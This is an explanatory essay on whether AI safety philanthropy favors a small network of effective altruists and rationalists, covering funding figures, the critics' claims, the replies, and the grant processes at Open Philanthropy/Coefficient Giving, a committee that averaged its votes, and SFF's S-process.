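# Does AI safety philanthropy favor a small insider network?

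## Who pays for AI safety work, and who counts as an insider?

AI safety work is research, policy work and training meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical researchers test what a model can do, study whether it pursues the goals its developers intended, and design safeguards that would still work if it did not. Policy researchers work on rules for AI companies and agreements between states. Funders also spend heavily on courses, fellowships and career grants that bring new people into the work, which they call fieldbuilding.

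Much AI safety work has depended on philanthropy. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that companies competing to build AI have a reason to spend too little on safety, because the rewards for a more capable system come quickly and go to the company, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall mostly on others. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. When it started funding the field in 2015, very few other donors took the subject seriously, so its early money went to training and to small research centers. Its CEO, Alexander Berger, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that in 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project of some students around Stanford. The project later became MATS, now a large training program for AI safety researchers, whose first cohort had five fellows. In a field that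 small, the people giving money and the people receiving it were bound to meet. Critics say the money still goes mainly to that circle, and defenders answer that knowing a researcher is useful evidence when research quality is hard to judge.

### The main funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organization in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Tuna has told Stanford PACS, a university center for the study of philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz always intended Open Philanthropy's research to serve other donors too. The new name, adopted on November 18, 2025, was meant to signal that ambition. The organization directed more than $1 billion in 2025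 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare, but only a little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

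The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is far smaller. It organizes giving for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, with advice from invited recommenders. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a total of $34.33 million, mostly for AI, but it includes $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor and is giving $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended in that year's main round, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by Manifund, which itself makes grants. Nearly half of that round therefore comes from the same fortune as most of Coefficient Giving's grants.

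The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations from the public and made mostly small grants, many of them to individuals. From 2017 onward it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000, and the total was roughly what SFF recommended in 2025 alone. In August 2026, the fund's managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing it. EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism platform that housed the LTFF, has started a successor with a new team and about $1 million from the LTFF's remaining balance.

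Two more funders move large sums, but their AI safety spending is harder to measure. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so most of the money it moves belongs to them. One of its own funds raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. Across everything it advised on, Longview directed over $75 million in 2025, about $60 million of it toward AI safety, according to Manifund. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that four people started in 2019, deploys up to $100 million a year, according to Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a profile on a nonprofit jobs site. That ceiling covers investments as well as grants, and animal welfare as well as AI. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts its grants at about $30 million in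 2025 and lists early investments in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Macroscopic is not asking the public for donations.

### How much has newer money changed?

Manifund's survey is meant to count only AI safety grants, so it allows a rough comparison between funders. The figures below are its estimates in millions of dollars, and the totals and shares are calculated from them.

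| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders, including the LTFF and its successor | 7 | 33 |
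| Total | 566 | 1,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |

So the largest funder's share has fallen from nearly three quarters to a little over half, while its own giving has more than doubled. (Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the $351 million that the organization reports, because it adds a second fund with a wider remit. Using the lower number, the 2025 share is 69%.)

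The fall in Coefficient Giving's share depends a good deal on one line of the table, the OpenAI Foundation. This nonprofit, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biological and cyber defense as well as the safety of models. By November 1 it had not published a list of those grants. Without the foundation, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share is 62%. The other projections are uncertain too. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected $350 million from Longview in 2026, and the November edition projects $200 million. The table also groups money by organization rather than by donor, so Moskovitz's contributions to SFF and to a new pooled fund called Lightcone Commons do not count as Coefficient Giving's.

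Governments and AI companies have no rows of their own, and the funding they offer outside researchers is still modest by comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a pooled fund of over £27 million called the Alignment Project, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million that AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. The companies also spend money on their own safety staff, but outsiders can't apply for it.

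Foundations with no roots in effective altruism have put large sums into AI, but little of that money has gone to AI safety. The clearest exception is Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, with $10 million for 27 academic projects in 2025. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made more than $75 million in AI grants that year, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025), and its recipients use AI for purposes such as farm advice and disaster relief. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a grant-search company's blog, describes a coalition of ten foundations that has committed $500 million over five years and whose first awards leaned toward civic education. Even the OpenAI Foundation's first wave of published AI grants, worth $40.5 million, went to 208 community organizations across the United States,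 according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

The biggest change may come from money that has mostly not arrived yet. The LTFF's closing announcement mentions billions of philanthropic dollars from employees of AI companies. The team behind its successor cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. These are forecasts, and I don't expect every new donor to bring in new people to judge grants. Coefficient Giving's staff say in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they are advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give. Open Philanthropy also paid some of Longview's early running costs. One group of advisers probably has more influence on the field than its share of the funding suggests.

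### Effective altruists and rationalists

The insider network that critics have in mind consists of two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationalists. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members have devoted money and careers to malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and many came to think that advanced AI was among the most serious and most neglected dangers. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website about reasoning well and the risks of AI. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety research group in Berkeley, California.

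Many people belong to both, including some at the funding bodies. Lightcone Commons has named fifteen evaluators, including Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, but also Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, and Lowe Lundin, who heads its successor. Oliver Habryka, who started Lightcone Commons, was also an LTFF fund manager and runs the organization behind LessWrong.

The overlap is densest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Open Philanthropy had its office and where MIRI and LessWrong's staff work. Oxford was the movement's academic home. The university housed the Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about long-term threats from AI. Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024) reports that the university closed the institute in April 2024 after 19 years. London has the government's AI Security Institute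 and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on problems like AI risk. In Washington the work is mostly policy, and Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there.

Neither community keeps a membership list. Many AI safety researchers have never been to an EA meeting, and some who have would reject the label. The largest funder has also paid for a good part of the EA community itself, so some of its ties to grantees exist because it paid to create them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community, along with global health and AI safety, among the things Open Philanthropy supported, and Coefficient Giving still invites proposals for EA programs and events.

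### Three kinds of insider

"Insider" can mean at least three things in this dispute, and people often switch between them without noticing. The grantee may have an institutional tie, which means having worked for the funder or for an EA or rationalist organization. A past grant alone doesn't count, since every renewal would then go to an insider. The grantee may have a personal tie to the grantmaker, as a friend, partner, housemate or close colleague. Or the grantee may share the funder's outlook and goals. Some agreement comes with any cause, since a malaria charity will naturally fund people who think malaria matters, so shared views make a grantee an insider only when the agreement goes further than the work requires.

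An applicant can have an institutional, personal or intellectual tie to a funder without having the other two, as three invented examples show. Nadia spent two years at the Centre for Effective Altruism organizing student groups. She left because she had come to think that talk of AI catastrophe was overblown, and she now wants money to study how chatbots mislead elderly users. Her only tie is institutional, since her grantmaker joined after she left and has never met her. Tomas is a chip engineer who has never worked for a community organization and finds the movement's arguments about the far future silly. His tie is purely personal, since he shared a flat with the grantmaker in graduate school and they still go climbing together. Mei teaches statistics in Jakarta, knows nobody in the field, and applies through a web form. Her tie is intellectual, since she has read LessWrong for years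 and agrees with the funder about nearly everything.

People tend to have several ties at once, since a job at a community organization is a good way to make friends there and absorb its views. Howie Lempel led Open Philanthropy's first work on global catastrophic risks in 2014. He then ran two of its major grantees, 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures UK, and returned in 2024 to lead its catastrophic-risk program (Berger 2024, *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*). Zach Robinson, Open Philanthropy's former chief of staff, became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

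Ties can also form after the funding begins. Berger, the funder's chief executive, mentions in his 2025 letter that his wife joined the staff of MATS, a grantee, that December. This was six years after the first grant, so the tie cannot explain why the funding began, although it could matter for renewals. Some large grants also go to people with no obvious tie of the first two kinds. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, which suggests that the grantmakers did not know him well beforehand. He presumably shares their view that the problem is urgent.

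The three ties also differ in how easy they are to detect. Anyone can check an employment history. A friendship usually becomes public only if the grantmaker discloses it, and views have to be pieced together from what a person has written, if anything. Suppose a funder supported only Nadia, Tomas and Mei. A researcher working from résumés and another working from a full set of disclosures would both report that one grantee in three was an insider, but they would mean different people.

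## What do the critics claim?

The strongest version of the criticism is that a handful of people control most of the money for AI safety and fund researchers who think as they do, some of whom are their former colleagues, friends or housemates. Critics say these funders publish little about why they chose one applicant over another, so outsiders can't tell whether a grantee was the best candidate or only the most familiar one. They also argue that because nearly everyone in the field depends on the same few funders, people with serious doubts keep quiet, and the field loses criticism that might have caught its mistakes.

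The criticism combines at least four claims: a few people control the money, grantees think like their funders, funders favor people they know, and funders keep their reasons private. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, one funder could control all the money but award grants by lottery, and many small foundations could each fund their founders' friends.

### Ten anonymous insiders

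The most detailed version of the charge is *Doing EA Better*, a post of more than 20,000 words on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. About ten effective altruists, calling themselves ConcernedEAs, published it in January 2023. They had written most of it before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the movement's biggest donors. The post covers EA as a whole, but most of the group worked on existential risk (threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects), and the group took most of its examples from that field.

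Nobody paid them to write the post, but they had a stake in the outcome. Most of them either held insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They wanted funders to support "heretical" work, and they suggested, among other things, that EA institutions recruit known critics and offer them something like a year's funding. They stayed anonymous because they depended on grants and feared that funders would hold the post against them. As a result, readers can't check what they report from experience, including their statement that they had several times seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the researchers were not "value-aligned" enough.

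### A few people control the money

ConcernedEAs describe Open Philanthropy's role in many areas of existential risk as "almost hegemonic". They write that almost all EA organizations either started or grew with its money, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, MIRI and Longview. Longview is itself a funder, so the number of funders overstates how many independent judgments an applicant can get. ConcernedEAs also worry that the people at the top know each other so well that an applicant who admits to unorthodox views in one application might never get money from anyone.

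Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, makes a similar point about training. It says that a close-knit group of donors with EA views pays for much of the training of new researchers, including the MATS and ARENA programs, partly because US federal agencies have shown little interest in this kind of research. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which gives the publication a reason to soften its criticism, although the article isn't especially gentle.

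Of the four claims this is the easiest to check, and Manifund's estimates already support it, since Coefficient Giving still supplies more than half of the money. What they leave open is whether the funders judge independently. Suppose Coefficient Giving turned a project down and SFF then funded it. One such case would mean little, but many of them would show that a rejected applicant has somewhere else to go. If rejection by one funder nearly always meant rejection by the rest, a field with thirteen funders would work much like a field with one. (It could also mean that the rejected projects were bad, so someone would have to look at the projects too.)

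None of this shows favoritism. A dominant funder could give everything to strangers.

### Grantees think like their funders

In EA, "value-aligned" describes someone who shares the community's outlook. ConcernedEAs complain that hardly anyone defines the term, and that when they asked, people talked vaguely about having similar values. They argue that in practice it means accepting "EA orthodoxy", their name for a whole package of views that the movement's central institutions hold.

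The package includes utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. It also includes attaching a probability to each belief and adjusting it as evidence comes in, and ranking causes by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Another large part is an approach to existential risk that treats each danger separately, prefers technical solutions, and measures the stakes by the vast numbers of people who might one day live in space. ConcernedEAs say that few of these views follow from wanting to do the most good.

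ConcernedEAs say that hiring and funding often select for a whole set of beliefs, including ones the work doesn't require, and favor inexperienced people who hold them over outside experts. An engineer who tests whether a model deceives its users, for example, has to think deception is a problem, but she doesn't need an opinion about settling the galaxy.

John Halstead, an EA researcher, gave the most substantial answer in the post's comments. He had worked in organizations with both EA and non-EA staff and found that the mixture made the work much harder. He argued that people who want to achieve something together have to agree on concrete questions as well as broad ideals, and that colleagues who disagree about whether stopping AI progress would be good, for example, will struggle to run a project together. He also disputed the research that ConcernedEAs had cited in favor of diverse groups.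 ConcernedEAs withdrew their claim that diversity helps along "essentially all dimensions", calling it sloppy writing. They agreed that a movement has to strike a balance, but still thought EA was much too far toward agreement.

Halstead's point is good, but it applies better to colleagues than to grantees. Colleagues have to settle many small questions together every day. A funder can pay for ten teams that disagree, and it has some reason to when nobody knows which research approach will work.

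Academic critics also offer an explanation for the likeness. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at CITP, Princeton's center for technology policy, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, follows the online debates and chooses a career to match.

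That student will already resemble the funders when she applies for a grant, even if the person reading her application ignores her views. So resemblance alone is weak evidence that grantmakers select for it. But the largest funder has paid for much of that community, so it may have helped create the resemblance years before it makes the grant.

Ahmed opposes much of what she studies. The hosts of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarize her as saying that the community depends on a sense of urgency it keeps reproducing, and that much of this urgency comes from American hostility to China. Her paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* with a wider political target. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society introduced the issue, and *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes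 their argument that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seems to limit what computer scientists can publish. Their complaint is about who sets the terms of debate, so it would apply even if every AI safety grantmaker were fair.

Funders' tastes may also affect which topics researchers choose. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts inside a model do) is misguided. Transformer quotes him blaming it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

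Counting the insiders among a fund's grantees can't show whether the fund favors them. Suppose half of the grantees once worked for an EA organization. The fund is favoring such people if only a tenth of equally able applicants had also worked for one, but not if half had. A proper test therefore needs data on rejected applicants and a measure of ability that doesn't reward people for using the right vocabulary. Even that test would miss people who never applied because they assumed they had no chance.

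### Funders favor people they know

In its best-known passage, *Doing EA Better* describes a "revolving door" between funders and grantees. Luke Muehlhauser, the director of MIRI, left to join Open Philanthropy in May 2015. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, and by the time of the post its total support for MIRI had passed $14 million. Helen Toner worked at GiveWell, then Open Philanthropy, then GovAI, which studies AI governance, and then CSET, a security and technology think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy funded both GovAI and CSET, and CSET had received close to $100 million. Six Open Philanthropy employees, about a tenth of its staff, had previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

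ConcernedEAs argue that the arrangement is unhealthy in any social system because it makes grantmakers more likely to judge their friends. They say they are not accusing Muehlhauser, Toner or anyone else of malpractice.

I think these examples prove less than readers often assume. All of them show institutional ties, but none shows a grant that Open Philanthropy would have refused to a stranger. Muehlhauser knew MIRI's strengths and weaknesses from the inside, which could have helped or hurt its chances of a grant. Toner moved from the funder to organizations it funded, so any favor to her would have depended on the goodwill of former colleagues. The six people from Oxford are evidence about the funder's hiring, and in a field with very few research centers, a funder that wanted experienced staff would have hired some from those centers whether or not it favored friends.

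Other critics point to financial and personal ties. *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* criticizes the charity then running the LTFF for using the fund to pay itself, including $177,000 in July 2021 for GovAI, one of its own projects. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which the model-testing organization METR grew, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. ConcernedEAs write that many of the movement's most powerful people are current or former close friends, flatmates or romantic partners, and cite 2019 LTFF disclosures about grants to housemates and friends.

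Those ties are real, but favoritism would mean that funders accepted proposals from people with ties that they would have rejected from strangers. One way to test this is to compare the least promising projects that a funder accepted from each group. If the connected applicants' projects turned out worse, the funder was probably setting a lower bar for them. If they turned out as well or better, that would be evidence against the claim. Comparing average results wouldn't work, because a few excellent projects from connected applicants could hide many weak ones funded as favors.

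Transformer's reporter found that people in the field generally seemed to handle these tensions in good faith. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for his own small team, told her it was much easier to assess someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet". That is a practical reason to favor acquaintances when time is short, but it also means strangers lose out without anyone intending it.

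### Funders keep their reasons private

ConcernedEAs describe the movement's decisions as opaque, made behind closed doors by people who don't have to answer questions they would rather avoid. They could find no good information on how well grantmakers predict which projects will succeed, or whether their predictions are improving. They proposed that funders commission outside evaluations of their work within six months and release any internal evaluations they had already done. More tentatively, they suggested publishing the minutes of grantmakers' meetings.

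Benjamin Hoffman had looked at the same problem from the perspective of small donors in *GiveWell*, an earlier essay on his blog. Good Ventures was paying for only part of what GiveWell's recommended charities could use and leaving the rest to the public. One possible justification was that Good Ventures had better uses for its money, because it would act on more unconventional advice from Open Philanthropy. Hoffman distinguished two versions of this argument. In the bold version, those other uses are better than GiveWell's top charities, in which case Good Ventures should give those charities nothing, or at least much less. In the mild version, the other uses are worse than the top charities but better than what small donors would do on their own.

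Hoffman found the bold version plausible but objected that Open Philanthropy neither claimed it was true nor gave reasons to believe it. The justification also assumes that the funder has useful information it can't easily share, so outsiders have to take its judgment on trust. In 2017 he went further and argued that the movement recommends itself.

His argument applies even to a funder that never gives grants to people it knows, because it could still ask the public for more trust than its published evidence justifies. The problem is worse in AI safety than in malaria prevention, where a skeptical donor can at least look up trials of bed nets.

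A fairly simple way to test how private the reasons are would be to take a random sample of grants and check whether the public record includes a reason that a knowledgeable outsider could dispute. An outsider could dispute "We expect this team to find out whether its method works on larger models within a year," and check it a year later, but has nothing to argue with in "We think highly of this team." A frank public account of an applicant's weaknesses could damage that person's career, which is a reason against complete openness. But this mostly applies to rejected applicants, so it is a weaker excuse for saying little about successful ones.

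### Where does the Bay Area come in?

People who repeat the charge often attach it to the Bay Area, but ConcernedEAs' original post never uses that phrase. It does say a lot about Silicon Valley's money and ideas. Most of the institutions it discusses are elsewhere, such as the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI in Oxford and CSET in Washington. MIRI is the only Bay Area organization among those in the revolving-door passage that took Open Philanthropy's money. ConcernedEAs bring up the Bay Area in the comments, where they tell Halstead that they had neglected the role of culture, and that much of EA's culture comes from the area's upper-middle-class tech world.

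A reporter for Transformer makes a much stronger version of the geographic claim. She writes that you would struggle to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers working in the same office or at one of the big AI companies. She describes funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings in a few cities, naming London as well as Berkeley and San Francisco, which are 13 miles apart.

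Comparing applicants with similar records and proposals who live in different places would test whether location affects who gets funded. Adding up grants by address wouldn't, because the money goes where the organizations are. If Berkeley applicants did better, and the gap closed after accounting for whom they knew, location would matter mainly as a way of meeting funders.

### Should the community decide instead?

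*Doing EA Better* ends with a long list of reforms. The most ambitious, which ConcernedEAs took from the researcher Zoe Cremer, is for the community to make EA funding decisions collectively within five years. This would begin with small pots of money in a safe cause area, each handed out by a different method. Under each method, people would collect and weigh arguments in public, then vote. Subject experts would always take part, sometimes with a random sample of EAs and sometimes with anyone who wanted to join. Meanwhile, other randomly chosen members would review an existing committee's decisions. The group also wanted the big funders split into smaller independent ones within three years and, less confidently, a share of the money given out by lottery after the worst proposals were removed.

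They proposed a rule to limit movement between funders and grantees. Funders could not hire researchers they had funded in roughly the previous five years, and a funder's staff could not join a grantee for about five years after leaving. Going by the dates in their post, the rule would not have stopped Open Philanthropy from hiring Muehlhauser, who joined before the MIRI grant they mention, though it would probably have applied to Toner.

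The sharpest response came in *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* (2023), which argued that a foundation's interest in a community gives the community no right to the foundation's money. If Moskovitz declined to hand over control, the reformers' only leverage would be to get organizations to refuse his grants, which would put many people's jobs at risk and scare off new donors. It also argued that Open Philanthropy's leaders, Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, made better funding decisions than almost any other EA, and that conflicts of interest and insularity were marginal problems by comparison. I find the point about ownership much more convincing than the last one, which relies on the disputed assumption that insularity leaves a funder's judgment mostly intact.

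A commenter under *The EA community does not own its donors' money* called the title "pretty inaccurate", arguing in part that donors won an entrepreneurial lottery in which other people also tried to earn money for EA and failed.

Moskovitz replied in the comments. He had considered Cremer's proposal seriously but gave up on it because he couldn't see how to define the voters. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at Asana, who later started a group that favors choosing decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein thought voters couldn't be defined well except by geography or by including the whole world. Moskovitz worried that people would join to capture the money, and recalled that a hostile takeover of the Sierra Club had nearly succeeded in 2015. He said he disliked having the responsibility, and suggested a board to hear complaints about conflicts of interest or retaliation, while Open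 Philanthropy would keep formal power.

Berger objected on principle, writing that the usual arguments for democracy support giving control to a much broader public than a self-selected movement. Another commenter applied this argument to bed nets, saying that an EA has no better claim to decide how to distribute them than the Kenyans who would sleep under them.

ConcernedEAs answered that they had never wanted to let just anyone vote. A voter might have to work at an EA organization, give away a certain share of income, keep a giving pledge for some years or take an active part in the movement's conferences. Few people would go to that trouble for a tiny chance of selection for a panel. These conditions answer Moskovitz's worry about takeovers fairly well, but they strengthen Berger's objection because they describe insiders. A vote among them would take power from a few grantmakers but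 give none to outsiders, such as a statistics lecturer in Jakarta who has never been to a conference.

The 2023 reply did accept one part of the plan. It argued that more openness and more community say in EA Funds' decisions seemed perfectly reasonable because EA Funds was a community project. The change would have covered the LTFF.

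## How do the funders choose whom to fund?

The main AI safety funders all rely on the judgment of a few people, but they combine those people's opinions in different ways. At Open Philanthropy, Mei, the invented statistics lecturer in Jakarta who knows nobody in the field, would have needed to interest one specialist. At the LTFF, she would have needed a high average score from managers who had probably never heard of her. At SFF, she still needs only one person to strongly support her application, provided someone there reads it.

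### One specialist at Open Philanthropy

At Open Philanthropy, a program officer or another staff member who knew the subject investigated an applicant and recommended a grant in an internal write-up. Holden Karnofsky described this system in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants will fail in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale. He and Cari Tuna both had to approve each grant, but he wanted the person who knew most about a cause to largely determine its strategy and grants. He planned to question staff less as he came to trust them, and he never required them to explain all their thinking.

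Karnofsky's case for this rests on expected value. By that measure, a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He was willing to fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail, and he thought a large group looking for a compromise would rarely choose extraordinary projects. His ideal grant began with a trusted staff member who was very excited about someone with an unusual approach that few others appreciated.

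Whom an applicant knew could matter early in this process. Open Philanthropy wanted its staff to form high-trust relationships with the best-informed people in a field and to back projects that those people found exciting. Mei would have had to impress one of them first, or write an application strong enough to succeed without their support. Her connections could matter again when staff judged her application. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had published criteria for its AI governance grants, including track record, cost-effectiveness and "strategic judgment", but it weighed them "holistically", without fixed points for each. Strategic judgment is much easier to assess after years of conversation than from a form.

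Karnofsky knew that this would sometimes lead to grants for friends. He considered it sound elsewhere, but wrong for hits-based giving, to "put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest" and intellectual "bubbles". He argued that a funder that sees a problem differently from most of the world will get its most useful advice from people who share its view. Open Philanthropy also hired specialists partly for their connections, so some program officers were friends with many of the people best suited to receive its grants.

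He used himself as an example. His interest in effective altruism had led him to befriend and live with people who shared it. Asking these friends not to advise him or seek funding would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He expected a very few projects to account for much of the good that Open Philanthropy did, so he thought that turning away his friends' ideas could greatly reduce that good.

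He admitted that such ties greatly raised the risk of bias. Staff had to disclose relevant connections to the people making the decision, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues who had no tie to the applicant. He also wanted them to understand the main issues themselves instead of relying on friends, and to ask how their relationships might be distorting their view. After all that, he still expected to recommend some grants that many of his friends supported and hardly anyone else did. (The required disclosure was internal. Since August 2017 the organization has not written publicly about its staff's personal relationships with grantees.)

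Karnofsky's argument is a better reason for funders to listen to their friends than to decide on their friends' grants. He could have taken a housemate's idea seriously and left the decision to a colleague who had never met the housemate. He might have answered that the colleague would understand the idea less well, especially if it was one of the strange projects he most wanted to find. But hits-based giving also makes favoritism hard to detect. Suppose that one in ten grants to strangers succeeds but only one in twenty grants to friends does. Twenty grants to each group would produce, on average, two successes among strangers and one among friends, and luck alone could easily produce that gap.

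The process also affected what outsiders could learn. Karnofsky feared that staff would avoid promising grants if they had to think about how to defend them in public, so other staff wrote the public explanation after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. This protected unusual projects, but it also meant that the published reasons came from someone who had not made the case for the grant.

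Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a newer statement that draws on the 2016 essay, omits the passage on conflicts of interest and bubbles and doesn't mention either topic elsewhere. Most of the surrounding grantmaking practices remain. Staff still form high-trust relationships with the best-informed people in their fields, and senior leaders still formally approve grants but often defer to the specialists closest to the work. Experienced staff can approve some discretionary grants quickly, and Coefficient Giving took one grant from proposal to approval in three days. The omission alone can't show whether staff now treat friends differently, because an organization might delete an awkward paragraph for many reasons.

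The newer principles are stricter in some ways. Coefficient Giving won't fund a project if its own staff aren't sure what success would look like, and staff forecast each grant's odds of success and track the results. Comparing the accuracy of forecasts for acquaintances and strangers could show whether staff overrate people they know. Coefficient Giving also looks for strong track records, which is reasonable but favors people who have already had a grant over people like Mei, who has no record in AI safety partly because nobody has funded her to work on it.

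### A committee that averaged its votes

Open Philanthropy used another method for some of its largest grantees in the EA community. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers read material from the organizations, met to discuss it, and voted individually on how to divide a set budget. Members could also vote to save some of the money. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the size of each grant.

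Open Philanthropy averaged its committee members' proposed grants to leave room for one member's enthusiasm. If a committee had four members, and one would give a charity $4 million while the others would give it nothing, the charity would get $1 million by averaging and nothing by majority vote. Averaging also limits how much one member can favor a friend, since raising a proposed grant by $4 million would raise the final figure by only $1 million. It doesn't correct for a preference that all the members share. Open Philanthropy picked advisers who knew the organizations well and described the committee as "a small set of close-in people", so in a community of this size many of them probably knew the staff too.

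Open Philanthropy said it wanted help because it provided much of these organizations' funding but did not understand their strengths and weaknesses well enough to oversee them as it wished. It also warned that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations had gone deeper than they had. Those donors may have given because they assumed an Open Philanthropy grant reflected close scrutiny. The committee ended in February 2022, and two specialist teams took over its work.

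### How SFF turns enthusiasm into money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process. By its account, recommenders and funders simulate many ways of delegating the money, using tables of how much good each recommender expects from extra funding. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)* (2021), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that when he was a recommender, Jaan Tallinn selected candidates he thought would do the job well, then used several rules of thumb and some randomness to pick the final group.

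Each recommender then set three numbers for an application: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. After several meetings, the recommenders locked their numbers. A computer program then took turns on their behalf, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant that recommender valued most at that point.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each, and the value of each extra dollar falls linearly, reaching zero at the amount in the fourth column.

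| Applicant | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Could use up to | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab | 10 | 0 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Think tank | 6 | 6 | $300,000 | $175,000 |
| Training course | 0 | 3 | $150,000 | $25,000 |

Ana gives all her money to the lab, because even her last dollar there is worth 5 to her, more than it would be at the think tank. Ben starts with the think tank and begins to split his money with the course once the value of another dollar at the think tank has dropped to 3. The lab therefore receives the largest grant although Ben thinks it is worthless, whereas it would get nothing if both recommenders had to agree.

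This helps odd projects because an applicant needs only one admirer. It would also help recommenders' friends if SFF had no rule about conflicts of interest. In 2021 the group voted on each conflict that a recommender declared, and a recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but not fund it. If Ana had to withdraw from judging the lab, it would get nothing. Mowshowitz had to withdraw from judging Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, and he believed that this cost it a decent amount of money.

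The curves also favor applicants who say they can use more money. If the lab had said it could use only $200,000, Ana's valuation would have fallen twice as fast, and the lab would have received about $158,000. Mowshowitz listed asking for lots of money and having a credible plan for spending it among the things most likely to get an applicant funded. He also advised applicants to describe their impact in a familiar form, avoid anything that made recommenders uncomfortable, and associate with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest.

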